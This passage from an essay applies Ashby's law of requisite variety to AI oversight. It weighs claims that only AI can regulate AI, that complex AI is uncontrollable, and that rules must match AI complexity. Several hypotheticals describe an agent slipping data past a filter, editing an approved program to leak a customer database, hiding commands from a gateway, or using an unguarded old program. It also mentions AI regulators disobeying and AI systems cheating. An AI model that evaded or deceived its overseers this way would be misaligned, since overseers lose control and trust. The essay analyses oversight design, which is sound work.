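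Ashby set very similar limits on intelligence and regulation. In *What is an intelligent machine?*, he writes that neither a human nor a machine can have more intelligence than its powers of receiving and processing information allow. He also held that a regulator can regulate only as well as its capacity as a communication channel allows.

A defender could therefore run the law backwards. Suppose an AI system reliably gets the right result against a wide range of disturbances, in a task where passive blocking is low and few outcomes are acceptable. By c ≥ r/(k·a), it must have many responses, so its success is evidence of its variety. This argument is valid, and it goes some way towards explaining why people associate the two. But the circuit breaker shows that it fails when passive blocking is high. And the variety it establishes is the AI's variety as a regulator in its own task. The overseers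 face a different table, with the AI as D and with E as whatever they care about. An engine that beats all comers must have a huge repertoire of replies, yet someone who only wants it to stop at five o'clock needs one switch. (An AI that plans to get round the switch changes the table, which is a further claim.)

Ashby's definition also includes the word "appropriate", which a count of states can't measure. In one of his examples, a man needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection. Picking a florist's number by mistake would also have been a 15.6-bit selection, because the figure measures how far someone narrowed the possibilities, not whether the choice was appropriate.

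The Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Intelligence* makes a related distinction between telling things apart and choosing well among them, and adds that Ross Ashby dealt mostly with choosing. Mick Ashby also lists variety and intelligence as separate conditions for an ethical regulator.

Ashby also separated generating from selecting in his designs for machines. The homeostat he built has four boxes of components that act on one another, each with a needle. When the needles drift from the centre, one part of the machine changes the boxes' settings at random until the needles settle there again. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without knowing which would work. Settling on one is a selection of about 18 bits. The random table provides the variety, and the part that rejects bad settings provides what Ashby would call intelligence.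 According to the introduction to a later reprint of the amplifier paper, generating possible moves or answers is fairly easy and no sign of great intelligence, while selecting the right ones is hard.

How well a system selects also depends on its method. Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10 to the power of 73 in the visible universe. A machine that tests a million atoms a second would need so many centuries that he could not write the number across the page. A searcher who can ask which half of the atoms contains the right one, and halve what remains every second, needs just over four minutes. Both pick the same atom from the same set, so they make the same selection of about 243 bits, but most people would call the second searcher far more capable.

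### Amplifying regulation

Ashby accepted that human intelligence is limited, but he thought people could regulate more than they can handle themselves. He noted that tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200, and he compared looking for a cleverer leader to Romans breeding stronger slaves when they needed the steam engine. He argued that a person could use a small amount of selection to bring about a larger amount, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve, which then separates out the stones.

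The last chapter of Ashby's book applies this to regulation. Suppose the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second and threatens someone's equipment. The owner can't correct each fluctuation by hand, but can choose a mains stabiliser from a manufacturer's catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. Choosing one item out of three is a selection of about 1.6 bits, and the stabiliser then makes a year of corrections that the owner could never have made.

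In the water bath example, the temperature needs correcting up or down 100 times a day, which makes 36,500 one-bit selections a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the builder gets roughly 36 times as much regulation over a year as he puts in. Similarly, twenty men may be unable to keep two thousand rooms at the right temperature and humidity by working the controls themselves, but able to do it by maintaining air conditioners.

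None of this breaks the law, because the law rules out direct magnification of regulation "but it does not prohibit supplementation." Ashby compares supplementation to a crane, which lets its driver use energy from elsewhere without creating any. In the air-conditioning example, the extra selection comes from the people who designed the machines and from the rooms, which pass their temperature directly to the conditioner, without a mechanic in between. So a regulator can have more capacity than the person who built it.

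An overseer with limited variety may therefore still be able to get a system regulated. But the catalogue must describe its contents correctly, and the owner must choose the right item. In Ashby's own proposal for an economic problem-solver, people would set a target, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and the machine would try out arrangements until one met it. His theorem shows that if the whole system settles down, it will settle in a state that meets the target. The theorem doesn't show that the system will settle, or that people would like everything else about the resulting economy.

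### When greater capability adds variety

The inference can also be supported without equating capability with variety. A more capable AI may find actions that its overseers never counted, and some of these may be disturbances that their defences don't stop.

Suppose the overseers of an AI agent have listed 100 ways it might send out a confidential file, and a single filter stops all of them. The only acceptable outcome is that the file is not sent, so r and k are both 100, a is 1, and one response is enough. Now a more capable agent finds 20 new routes. If the filter stops those too, r and k both rise to 120 and one response is still enough. If the filter lets them through, and no other response stops more than 100 routes, r is 120, k stays at 100, and the overseers need at least two responses. The formula gives only a minimum, and if each new route needs its own response, they need 21.

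The agent might instead find a way to get half of the old routes past the filter. Then r stays at 100, but if no other response stops more than 50 routes, k falls to 50 and the minimum again rises to two. The agent has weakened the passive blocking without adding a new kind of disturbance to the list.

Ashby treats size in a similar way. He writes that large systems are often hard to regulate, but usually because of the variety of their disturbances rather than size itself. A system with more parts tends to have more disturbances, because each part can start in an unknown state and let in outside influences. Capability could increase variety in the same indirect way.

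Greater capability can also make regulation easier. A poor translator makes many kinds of mistake, so the editor needs many kinds of correction. As the translator improves, there are fewer kinds of mistake to correct and the editor's job gets easier. The same AI system could become easier to regulate for errors and harder to regulate for leaks, because these are different essential variables with different tables. To show that greater capability has made regulation harder, a writer needs to identify the new actions, or the old ones that now get through, and show that existing responses don't cover them.

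## Can only AI regulate AI?

People who argue that only AI can regulate AI usually say that AI systems act too fast, too often and too obscurely for human inspectors to follow, so other AI systems must inspect them. Most versions of the argument don't rely on Ashby, but they are similar enough to his law of requisite variety that a reader could easily take the law as their proof.

### From human inspectors to AI guardians

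The most direct version of this claim is in an article about an AI bill in the Brazilian Senate, published in The AI Journal (2023) and also posted on a Stanford Law School website. Its author argues that manual analysis will never keep up with AI, so the machinery of legal regulation has to match AI's speed and scale, and that this requires using AI to regulate AI. The detailed proposal is less sweeping because it keeps humans involved. The author expects human regulators to fail if they work manually and alone, and wants AI tools for the companies that build AI, for licensed independent auditors and for government. Auditors would add human cross-checks, and the people and their representatives would still decide the content of the law.

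Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Keeping AI Legal*, had already proposed "AI Guardians", programs that watch other AI programs and keep them within the law. They imagine a bank whose lending program turns down Black applicants with credit scores as good as those of white applicants it accepts. A court wants to know whether the programmers told the program to use race or it learned to do so from the data. The Etzionis think no human expert could find the answer by examining the program, so the court would need another AI program to do it. In a companion article in *Communications of the ACM*, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, they write that "AI needs to be guided by AI", but they ask only that AI provide the oversight "at least in part".

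Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is more doubtful. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (2022), he asks whether the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI justify giving it a larger part in regulating itself. He thinks designers can build legal requirements into software and engineers can use audit trails to find and correct failures. He compares self-regulation by AI to self-regulation by industry. Both can help set standards, but he wants politically accountable people to draw the red lines and have final oversight.

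Unlike all these writers, who argue from speed, scale or opacity, Telukunta and colleagues argue from Ashby. Their CASE Framework, named for its four parts, applies control theory to single agents, complex adaptive systems to groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics to teams of people and agents, and engineering operations to whole fleets. The law of requisite variety belongs to supervisory cybernetics. They also endorse a division of labour in which machines absorb variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. They credit this idea to practitioners but cite only a "trade press synthesis", without naming any particular work.

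### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out a full argument from the law to the conclusion that only AI can regulate AI. It would go something like this:

1. AI produces more variety than people can answer.
2. A regulator must match the variety of what it regulates.
3. Only AI has that much variety.
4. So only AI can regulate AI.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, but each of them needs qualifying.

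The claim about people rests on the contrast Telukunta and colleagues draw between growing fleets of agents and fixed human variety. Twenty agents that can each take any of ten actions have 10 to the power of 20 possible combinations of actions. But twenty supervisors, each watching one agent and able to respond differently to each of its ten actions, have just as many combinations of responses, because each supervisor adds the same 3.3 bits of variety as each agent. One person's capacity is fixed, but the CASE Framework itself recommends that each team oversee the agents it owns, which adds people as the fleet grows.

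A good reply to this is that agents interact. Two actions that are harmless separately may be harmful together, and supervisors who each see only one agent would miss the combination. But those supervisors would lack information about the disturbance, so giving them more responses wouldn't help. An AI supervisor that saw only one agent would have the same problem.

People aren't short of possible responses either. Someone who can reply with any ten letters has about 141 trillion to choose from, so overseers rarely fail for lack of different responses.

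The premise that a regulator must match the system it regulates is the popular version of the law, which holds only in a special case. The Etzionis reject it in Communications of the ACM, where they write that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, giving a circuit breaker as an example. They say the guardian only has to be capable enough that the system can't outwit or bypass it.

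### What the regulator is made of

Even if a regulator needs a great deal of variety, the law doesn't require it to be an AI system. Ashby states the theorem in terms of rows, columns and outcomes, without specifying what the regulator is made of. Anything that produces enough different responses, and matches them to the right disturbances, meets the condition.

Suppose a company has 200 agents and 500 software tools. A plain list can hold a yes or a no for each of the 100,000 pairs of agent and tool. When an agent tries to use a tool, a gateway looks up the pair and allows or refuses the request. The gateway needs no intelligence to distinguish 100,000 cases this way, and it can handle thousands of requests a second.

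Several controls in the CASE Framework work this way. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving each agent access only to the tools it needs and checking every call. They also recommend caps on spending, computing and running time, which the gateway enforces regardless of the agent's instructions, and limits on traffic between groups of agents so that a fault in one group doesn't spread to the rest. A rate limiter only has to count requests and hold back any above the limit, which requires no information about the agent's goal.

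Their study of failures gives some idea of how far such controls might go. They attribute 52 of 62 documented AI agent failures mainly to the control of a single agent, meaning that a well-designed control loop around that agent would have prevented them. These include most of the breakdowns in oversight, which they think a permission boundary or a circuit breaker would have contained. The evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, assigning each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it pushes the count towards single agents. Language models also classified the failures, with the first author settling disagreements, and nobody reran the incidents with the controls in place. Some of the single-agent controls also use AI, so the 52 failures can't all be counted as ones that a simple list would have prevented.

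Simple controls fail when the harm depends on meaning. Suppose an agent with permission to email customers paraphrases a confidential document in a message. A permission list would not stop it, because the agent, the tool and the address are all allowed. Catching the leak requires reading the message and recognising what it reveals, which a language model may be able to do faster than a person. The premise that only AI can do the job may be true for tasks like this because people read too slowly, but experiments would have to show it.

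In the Etzionis' story about a bank, applicants compare credit scores with the bank's decisions to prove that it discriminated, which needs no AI. If the essential variable is the gap in how the bank treats equally creditworthy applicants, a regulator can measure the gap and order the bank to close it without knowing what caused it. The court needs to look inside the program to decide who is to blame, but assigning blame is not regulation in Ashby's sense.

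### Setting the target and holding it

The best support in Ashby's book for using AI as a regulator comes shortly after the law, where Ashby separates the regulator from the controller, C, who sets the target.

In Ashby's three-by-three table, R can force any of three letters. If C sets the target as *a*, R responds to each of D's moves with the column that gives *a*. C can change the target every turn, for example to *a, b, a, c, c, a*, and R will produce that sequence whatever D does. C therefore completely controls the outcome without matching or even seeing D's moves.

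In one of the exercises that follow, C wants to send 20 bits a second through to the outcome, while D produces 5 bits a second of noise. The table would let only 2 of those 5 bits through if R never changed its move. R must therefore receive at least 20 bits a second from C and at least 2 from D. The 20 bits depend on how much C wants the outcome to vary, not on how varied the disturbances are. For example, someone who sets a thermostat once a year sends it only a few bits in that year.

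This is a sound basis for the idea that machines absorb variety while people set boundaries, as long as a regulator with enough variety works for those people.

Ashby introduces C as a controller "whom R must obey", so the theorem assumes obedience and does not establish it. In the same table, an R that ignored C and always produced *b* would satisfy the law equally well, since the outcome would have no variety. R's ability to force any letter gives C complete control if R obeys, but otherwise lets R impose a letter of its own. An argument for AI regulators therefore needs the further premise that the AI regulator will pursue the target people give it, and the evidence for that must come from something other than Ashby's law.

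An AI regulator might also fail C even if it obeys. Telukunta and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model tend to fail together. If the regulator shares a model with the agents it watches, it may overlook the mistakes they make. It would still have all its responses available, but the ones it chose would carry little information about the disturbances that matter. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different models where a failure would be serious.

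C can't easily check R's work by watching for signs of trouble. Ashby observes that a good regulator keeps information about disturbances from reaching the essential variables. With a good autopilot, for example, passengers can't tell whether the air outside is gusty, so a smooth flight may mean that the autopilot is good or that the air is still. C can learn more by creating disturbances on purpose. The CASE Framework includes drills in which staff shut down agents or feed them corrupted results to see whether the safeguards work. Drills give evidence only about the disturbances that someone thought to include, and C still needs a way to measure the outcome that doesn't pass through R.

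There may also be more than one C. In the Etzionis' scheme, some guardians would serve a product's makers and users, others would serve the courts, and "ethics bots" would follow the individual user's moral preferences. A passenger in a hurry and a traffic authority would give a self-driving car different targets. In Communications of the ACM, the Etzionis propose that values the community enforces by law bind everyone and that users decide the rest. They want people to have the ultimate say over both the guardians and the systems the guardians monitor, with an off switch for each.

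Chesterman gives a reason not to solve the problem by adding another layer of AI. He argues that if the law forbids handing certain government functions to machines, nobody can leave the enforcement of that ban to the same machines. He is more hopeful about AI systems that report on their own compliance, and thinks they could be more candid than people if their instructions were clear. But in a footnote he cites research on AI systems that learned to cheat. Honest self-reporting, too, depends on whether the system obeys its instructions.

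### A hundred actions a minute

Arguments about speed are stronger than arguments about variety, and an example shows why the two are separate. Suppose an AI agent takes 100 actions a minute, and a reviewer must allow or refuse each one before it takes effect. The reviewer should refuse 1% of the actions, and those actions follow no pattern.

Each decision has two possible answers, but one of them is rare, so a correct answer carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average. At 100 actions a minute, that is about 8 bits a minute. Ashby's general could dictate orders at 500 bits a minute, so a person could easily send this much.

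Almost none of the variety in the agent's actions calls for a different response, as with the sea around Ashby's ship. Counting all its possible actions would give a very different figure. If each action were equally likely to be any of a million, the agent would produce about 2,000 bits a minute, four times what the general could dictate.

The difficulty is finding out which is which. If a person needs 30 seconds to read and judge an action, the company needs 50 reviewers working at once to keep up with a single agent that takes 100 actions a minute. Together they produce 8 bits of correct decisions a minute. They are limited by the time it takes to read and judge each action, which Ashby's law doesn't measure.

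A simple program can save much of this time. Suppose a permission list safely clears 95 of the 100 actions because they only open public files, and all the bad actions are among the other five. Three reviewers are then enough. One in five of the actions they see is bad, so their correct decisions carry about 3.6 bits a minute, and the list supplies the other 4.5 of the original 8. The list uses no AI, although someone had to know that opening public files was safe.

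The company could also slow the agent down, which Chesterman notes is how regulators responded to high-frequency trading. If the agent were limited to six actions a minute, three people could read everything it did, but it would lose most of its speed. That loss is acceptable for some tasks, but for others it removes the reason for using an agent.

As the volume grows, these options stop being enough. At 10,000 actions a minute, a list that clears 95% of them leaves 500, enough to occupy 250 reviewers at once. If the company can't find 250 reviewers, slow the agents down or let any of those actions go ahead unread, it needs automation that can read them. That conclusion depends on how fast people read, how many are available and how many mistakes are tolerable, all of which a company can find out. At present the automation would probably be a language model, and the company would still need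 to know how often the model clears an action that a careful person would have stopped.

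## Does the law show that complex AI cannot be regulated?

A more pessimistic view is that a sufficiently complex AI system cannot be controlled, whether people or machines do the regulating. Ashby's law can seem to prove this. If the AI has more possible moves than any regulator has responses, it seems that the regulator will have no response to some of them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites Ashby to support a conclusion of this kind. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he considers what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence (an AI more intelligent than any person) that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can't permanently control such a system, because no design for a controllable one exists. By "impossible" he wants to mean mathematically proven from stated axioms, rather than "I can't see any way to do that." He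 borrows this distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

### What Yampolskiy takes from cybernetics

His own proof doesn't use the law. It starts from four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order.

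Yampolskiy argues that explicit control can fail because an AI given the order "Disobey!" violates it whatever it does. This paradox shows that one order has no correct response. But a perfectly loyal human servant couldn't obey that order either, and the paradox gives no reason to expect an AI to ignore an order to stop. Of the other kinds of control, delegated control leaves the AI in charge, and the remaining two trade some control for some safety.

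Yampolskiy then surveys thirteen fields for known impossibility results, followed by fifteen topics from AI safety research. Ashby's work and that of Touchette and Lloyd appear under control theory, one of the thirteen fields, mostly in quotations. He concedes that quoting in this way forces him to "cherry-pick". He also says that a single sound argument would be enough, so his conclusion could hold without Ashby's law.

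Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments don't involve variety. One uses Rice's theorem, from computer science, which rules out a general test for whether an arbitrary program has a property such as safety. AI safety researchers reply that they don't have to test arbitrary programs, because they can design one to be safe. Yampolskiy's answer depends on who builds AI and how. He notes that a big machine-learning conference may draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he estimates, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI.

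One passage he quotes from Ashby is about regulators that detect a disturbance only through the error it causes. A simple thermostat, for example, reacts only after the bath it heats has cooled. The better it works, the smaller the errors and the less information it receives, so it can never be perfect.

This limit doesn't apply to every regulator. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) explains that a regulator which senses the cause of a disturbance directly can, in principle, leave no error. For example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already sensed the cold. Correcting an AI only after it has done damage is like using a simple thermostat, which reacts only once the temperature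 has changed, while checking each command before it runs is more like sensing the cold through the skin. Even the thermostat's remaining error may not matter if, for instance, a water bath only has to stay between 36 and 37°C.

Yampolskiy relies more on Conant and Ashby's main theorem. He writes that people can't model superintelligent systems, "which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control." The abstract he quotes says that the simplest fully successful regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system it regulates, which suggests a copy that matches it part for part. The theorem itself requires only that the simplest optimal regulator follow a mapping from the system's events to its own responses, which means that it always gives the same response to the same event. A regulator is optimal in this sense if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible.

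To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes uses different responses to the same event, and two of them lead to different outcomes. It could use the one that leads to the more likely outcome more often. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the responses it uses for one event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

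A "model" in this sense can give the same response to many different events. The circuit breaker's rule, which assigns a million load conditions to two moves, counts as a model of the circuit, although nobody could reconstruct the circuit from it. Conant and Ashby remark that "isomorphism" seems to have as many possible definitions as "model". So a person who can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning might still have an adequate rule for when to cut its power. The theorem leaves open whether such a rule exists.

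Yampolskiy applies requisite variety to AI in a single sentence. He argues that the world presents nearly infinite possibilities, so a superintelligence would have to keep creating new knowledge to have enough variety to be safe, and nobody could limit its outputs without taking away variety it needs. But the law sets only a minimum number of moves. A hospital's dispensing robot may need thousands of different prescriptions, yet removing its ability to order explosives would not harm patients. A large dose of morphine is a harder case, because it is right for some patients and fatal for others. Whoever limits the robot must be able to tell those patients apart, and shortening its list of outputs would not help.

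Later, without naming Ashby, Yampolskiy comes close to the popular version of the law. He argues that a narrow AI has a finite number of choices, so people could in theory counteract every bad one, whereas a general AI has infinitely many and no number of patches will ever be enough. But one response can deal with infinitely many disturbances. A login page can refuse an endless number of wrong passwords with the same message. (His claim that the controlling mechanism must be at least as smart as the AI is about capability, not variety.)

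The law does support Yampolskiy if "fully controlled" means what he describes in some parts of the paper, where complete control of an intelligence would include setting every relevant aspect of it precisely, such as holding its IQ between 70 and 80. Someone who wanted to fix every detail of an AI's output would have to supply as much variety as the output contains, and might as well do the work without the AI. But Yampolskiy also describes control as having the final say over what the system does, and a veto can take much less variety.

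### Ashby on very large systems

Near the end of his paper, Yampolskiy quotes Lipton's remark that when a proof shows no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, people should look carefully at other kinds. Ashby treats his own law in much the same way in his chapter on very large systems.

Ashby wrote the chapter for people like ecologists, economists and psychotherapists. He notes that a psychotherapist tries to regulate a sick brain about as large as his own. Their difficulties usually come from the variety in the disturbances, he writes, and "largeness in itself is not the source." The complexity of an AI system therefore doesn't determine whether anyone can regulate it.

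Pessimists could fairly quote a warning in the same chapter that a regulator with a fixed channel capacity faces "an absolute limit" on what it can achieve. Ashby compares this to statistics, where people assumed that a cleverer statistician could always get more information out of the same data until Ronald Fisher showed that there was a maximum. He says a regulator should likewise try to get near its maximum, with "no extravagant ideas of what is achievable."

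A regulator with limited capacity can still regulate some things, and it can choose which. Ashby's ecologist might be able to control viral infections but not bacterial ones, or the other way round. Similarly, the overseers of an AI system could concentrate on preventing a few disasters and not try to control the wording of its emails.

Ashby lists three ways in which regulation that looks impossible may prove possible. The first is to accept a wider range of outcomes, which raises a in the formula c ≥ r/(k·a). He calls this "somewhat trivial", which is true mathematically, but for the overseers of an AI it could mean tolerating some harm. The second is to enlarge the regulator, which raises c. The third is to find constraints in the disturbances, which shows that r is smaller than it seemed. He doesn't promise that any of these will be available. When regulation isn't possible, the organism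 dies, which he calls "an extremely common outcome that must not be forgotten."

Ashby spends most of his discussion on constraints. A disturbance may have many components, and multiplying their possibilities together gives an enormous number. If the components depend on one another, the real number is smaller, and anyone who relies on the first estimate may wrongly conclude that regulation is impossible. If a regulator can't grow and its standards can't drop, Ashby considers finding a constraint the "only hope".

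Repetition is the constraint that interests Ashby most in this chapter. A cough reflex removes one particle of dust after another, and a lifeboat goes out many times. Ashby has trouble thinking of a regulator that acts only once. His example is an observatory preparing to photograph a supernova, which its director is unlikely to see twice. Yampolskiy expects people to get only one chance to deal with the worst case in AI. If he is right, they can't rely on learning from repeated attempts. Ashby's director can still prepare by making a table of where the star might appear, whether it will be day or night, and which plates and filters are available. If the table includes every case, it will show whether he can get his photograph in all of them.

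### A gateway for a million commands

The number of moves an AI can make does little to determine whether it can be regulated, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI agent works on a company's computers through a gateway that can pass or block each command. A command consists of 20 yes-or-no fields, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible commands. Each command the gateway passes has a different effect, while all the commands it blocks have the same result, which is that nothing happens.

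A gateway that always passes commands lets through all 20 bits of the agent's variety, while one that always blocks them lets through none. The "block" column of the table has the same outcome in every row, so Ashby's no-repeat condition fails completely, and k is 1,048,576. If "nothing happens" is the only acceptable outcome, the formula gives a minimum of one move. The gateway can therefore keep the outcome constant by blocking every command without inspecting any of them.

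Touchette and Lloyd have a term for this in their limit on control, which Yampolskiy quotes but doesn't develop. Write ΔH_closed for the entropy that a controller can remove when it observes the system, ΔH_open for the most it can remove blind, and I(X;C) for the information it gathers about the system's state. Then

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the same inequality and mentions a related limit on how well cells can control fluctuations in their own molecule numbers. People who remember the inequality only as saying that each bit of information removes at most one bit of entropy leave out the first term on the right. When the gateway blocks everything and the commands are equally likely, that term is 20 bits and the second is zero.

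The agent now does no work, though, and the company presumably wants the gateway to pass useful commands and block harmful ones. Suppose 1,024 of the commands are harmful and the rest are useful. Passing every command would be right for 1,047,552 of them, so k is now that number, a is 1, and the formula gives a minimum of slightly more than one move. The gateway therefore needs two moves, and it has two, pass and block, so its answer to each command carries at most one bit.

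The hard part is knowing which commands to block. A complete list, with one bit for each command, would take up about 131 kilobytes, less than many photographs, but someone would have to fill it in correctly. At 30 seconds a command, one person working day and night would need 364 days.

All three of Ashby's solutions apply here. The company could enlarge the regulator by hiring 50 reviewers, who would finish in just over a week if they also worked day and night. It could accept a wider range of outcomes. If every harmful command contacts an outside computer, and one of the 20 fields marks such contact, the gateway could block all 524,288 commands with that mark, but the company would lose more than half a million useful ones.

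The company could also look for a constraint. Suppose its records show that in the agent's ordinary work, the values of fifteen fields always follow from the other five. The agent then uses only 32 different commands, and one person can check them in 16 minutes. The gateway can enforce the constraint by blocking every other command until somebody approves it, though unusual but useful tasks will then have to wait.

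### Hidden moves and changing tables

A pessimist can reply that this example is too easy, because the gateway sees every command and blocking a command always works. R has the same advantages in Ashby's game, since it sees D's move before choosing its own and the table never changes. A capable AI might be able to hide commands from the gateway and get around its blocks.

Suppose one of the approved commands runs a program that produces the weekly sales report. Using other approved commands, each harmless by itself, the agent edits the program so that it sends the customer database to a stranger. The gateway receives the same 20 bits whether the program will produce the report or leak the database. It has the right response to each case, but adding more responses wouldn't help because those bits don't indicate which case it is. If the two cases are equally likely, either response will be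 wrong half the time.

The gateway could still block that command every time, but the company would lose its sales reports. As the agent gets better at hiding what it does, the gateway has to block more useful work to stay safe. This fits Yampolskiy's view that increasing either capability or control reduces the other. But this argument assumes that the agent can hide its moves.

Hiding is a more serious problem than unpredictability, another of the obstacles on Yampolskiy's list. Touchette and Lloyd discuss the logistic map, a simple formula that turns one number into the next and can behave chaotically. If uncertainty about the number doubles at each step, an error of one part in a million grows as large as the whole range in about 20 steps, so nobody can predict far ahead. A controller can still hold the number near a target by making small adjustments to the formula if it keeps measuring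 the number. Because the uncertainty doubles, it must gather at least one bit per step, and in practice somewhat more. If the number is hidden from the controller, it can't hold the number near the target.

Blocking may also stop working if the agent finds an old program on the company's network that accepts instructions that haven't gone through the gateway. The "block" column then no longer has "nothing happens" in every row, so even a gateway that blocks everything can't hold the outcome constant. This worry has some basis, since AI agents reached outside systems without authorization in 2026.

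Ashby's theorem can accommodate the old program, but only if the company knows about it. Since Ashby lets people redraw the boundary between the disturbances and the table, the company could count each command sent through the gateway and each command sent through the old program as separate disturbances. The table would then be fixed again, with twice as many rows. But nobody can list undiscovered routes the way the observatory director can list every part of the sky where a star might appear.

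The reply therefore shows that the gateway doesn't prove a complex AI is safe. It doesn't show that regulation is impossible either, because a minimum worked out from the wrong table supports neither conclusion. To conclude from hidden moves and unknown routes that regulation is impossible, the pessimist would have to show that a capable AI will always find some way to deceive or get round its regulator, whatever people build. That may be true of some future systems, and the danger may be serious well before it is true of any. But the evidence has to come from tests of what agents do, the record of past break-ins, and what computer scientists know about how far anyone can secure or verify software.

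## Must regulation be as complex as the AI it governs?

Cyberneticians such as Ashby use "regulation" to mean keeping an essential variable within limits, while lawyers use it to mean making and enforcing rules. A country that has forty pages of rules about clean rivers, but whose rivers are still polluted, has plenty of regulation in the lawyer's sense and very little in Ashby's.

An argument for complex AI law can slide from Ashby's meaning to the lawyer's. It starts from the premise that AI systems can do a great many things, so whatever keeps them within limits needs a lot of variety, and concludes that the rules must be as detailed as the systems. But it is inspectors, judges, companies and their machines that notice disturbances and respond to them. The statute is more like the orders that C gives to R, so its text may need very little variety even if the regulator as a whole needs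 a lot.

Loose statements of Ashby's law make it easier to conclude that regulation must be as complex as the AI it governs. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* defines variety as the number of distinct elements, and holds that a system can be stable only if it has at least as many as its context. This condition ignores which outcomes count as acceptable. A paperweight is a counterexample, since it has only one state but stays in place through any number of draughts. "Elements" could also mean almost anything, including the clauses of a statute.

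### Pages, cases and responses

Someone who wants the law to be as complex as AI could be asking for longer rules, rules that distinguish more cases, or an authority with more responses. A body of law can have a lot of one and little of another. "Drive no faster than the sign says" is a short rule, but it allows a different limit on every stretch of road. A building code might run to 500 pages and still sort every application into "allowed" and "refused". An official who can only close a factory or leave it open has two responses, however many cases the law distinguishes.

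Only the number of responses available to an authority corresponds to c in Ashby's formula. The number of cases it can distinguish also matters, because it can't respond differently to situations it can't tell apart. The length of its rules doesn't appear in the theorem.

Even a regulator's responses are hard to count, as the European Commission's powers show. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, which other firms build into their own products. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

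That makes eight powers, or 3 bits if the Commission uses one at a time. If it can use them in any combination, it has 256 responses. Fines alone, counted in whole euros, give it more than 15 million responses, or about 24 bits.

These figures mean little without knowing what outcome the Commission wants. A fine of €9,000,001 serves the same purpose as one of €9,000,000. If the aim is to keep models that help strangers make nerve gas off the EU market, withdrawal works against any such model, regardless of what else it can do, though it works less well if people have already downloaded copies. But all eight powers together could not ensure that no model ever gets a date wrong. For most aims in between, the Commission will probably run short of information before it runs short of responses, because it has to find out which models are dangerous and why.

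### Requisite complexity

The idea that a controller must match the complexity of what it controls is called the "law of requisite complexity". Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, starts with an industrial robot that installs four types of screw. The robot has to distinguish four situations and act differently in each, or six if its owners add two more types. This is a fair use of Ashby's law if each type of screw needs a different action.

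Gershenson then says that variety can be seen as a synonym of complexity, citing a 2004 paper by the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, and concludes that an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. If "complexity" means variety, this is just the popular version of Ashby's law and has the same exceptions. Any other meaning would require a new proof, which Gershenson doesn't give.

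He gives complexity another meaning. He measures "emergence" by Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 to 1. "Self-organization" is high when emergence is low, and complexity is the product of the two. Complete order and complete randomness therefore both have a complexity of zero.

If self-organization is simply one minus emergence, an example shows that the law of requisite complexity is false under this measure. Suppose D and R each have eight possible moves, so each has a maximum entropy of 3 bits. D uses only three of its moves, one of them half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, its emergence is 0.5 and its complexity is 0.25. Four of R's moves work against D's most frequent move, and two work against each of the others. R picks at random among the moves that work, so it uses all eight equally often. Its emergence is 1 and its complexity is zero.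 R never fails and has twice as much entropy as D, but it is less complex than D, which contradicts the law.

Gershenson also reports that traffic lights which adjusted themselves to passing cars performed close to the best possible at all traffic densities. They fell furthest short at the densities where they were less complex than the traffic. This suggests that his measure is useful for designing traffic lights, but it gives no reason to think that a statute should be as complex as a neural network.

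### Matching at every scale

Work on scale has produced a theorem. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that the usual statement of Ashby's law assumes that differences between states are all about the same size. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* concludes that larger changes in the environment call for larger-scale responses, although a coarser description of the environment may then be enough.

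In *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, Alexander Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam express this mathematically. They count two states of the environment as one if the system doesn't need to respond to them differently, so the comparison might exclude most of what an AI system can do from the start. They then divide the system and its environment into parts and match each part of the system with a part of the environment. One of their examples is a country in which each region has its own needs and its own policy.

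A simple example is a country with two towns. Each town has one of two possible needs, and each need calls for its own policy. The complexity at scale 1 is the information it takes to describe both towns together. The complexity at scale 2 is the information the two towns share.

| | Bits at scale 1 | Bits at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs of schools, which differ independently | 2 | 0 |
| Needs of trade, which are the same in both towns | 1 | 1 |
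| One national policy for both towns | 1 | 1 |
| Each town decides independently | 2 | 0 |

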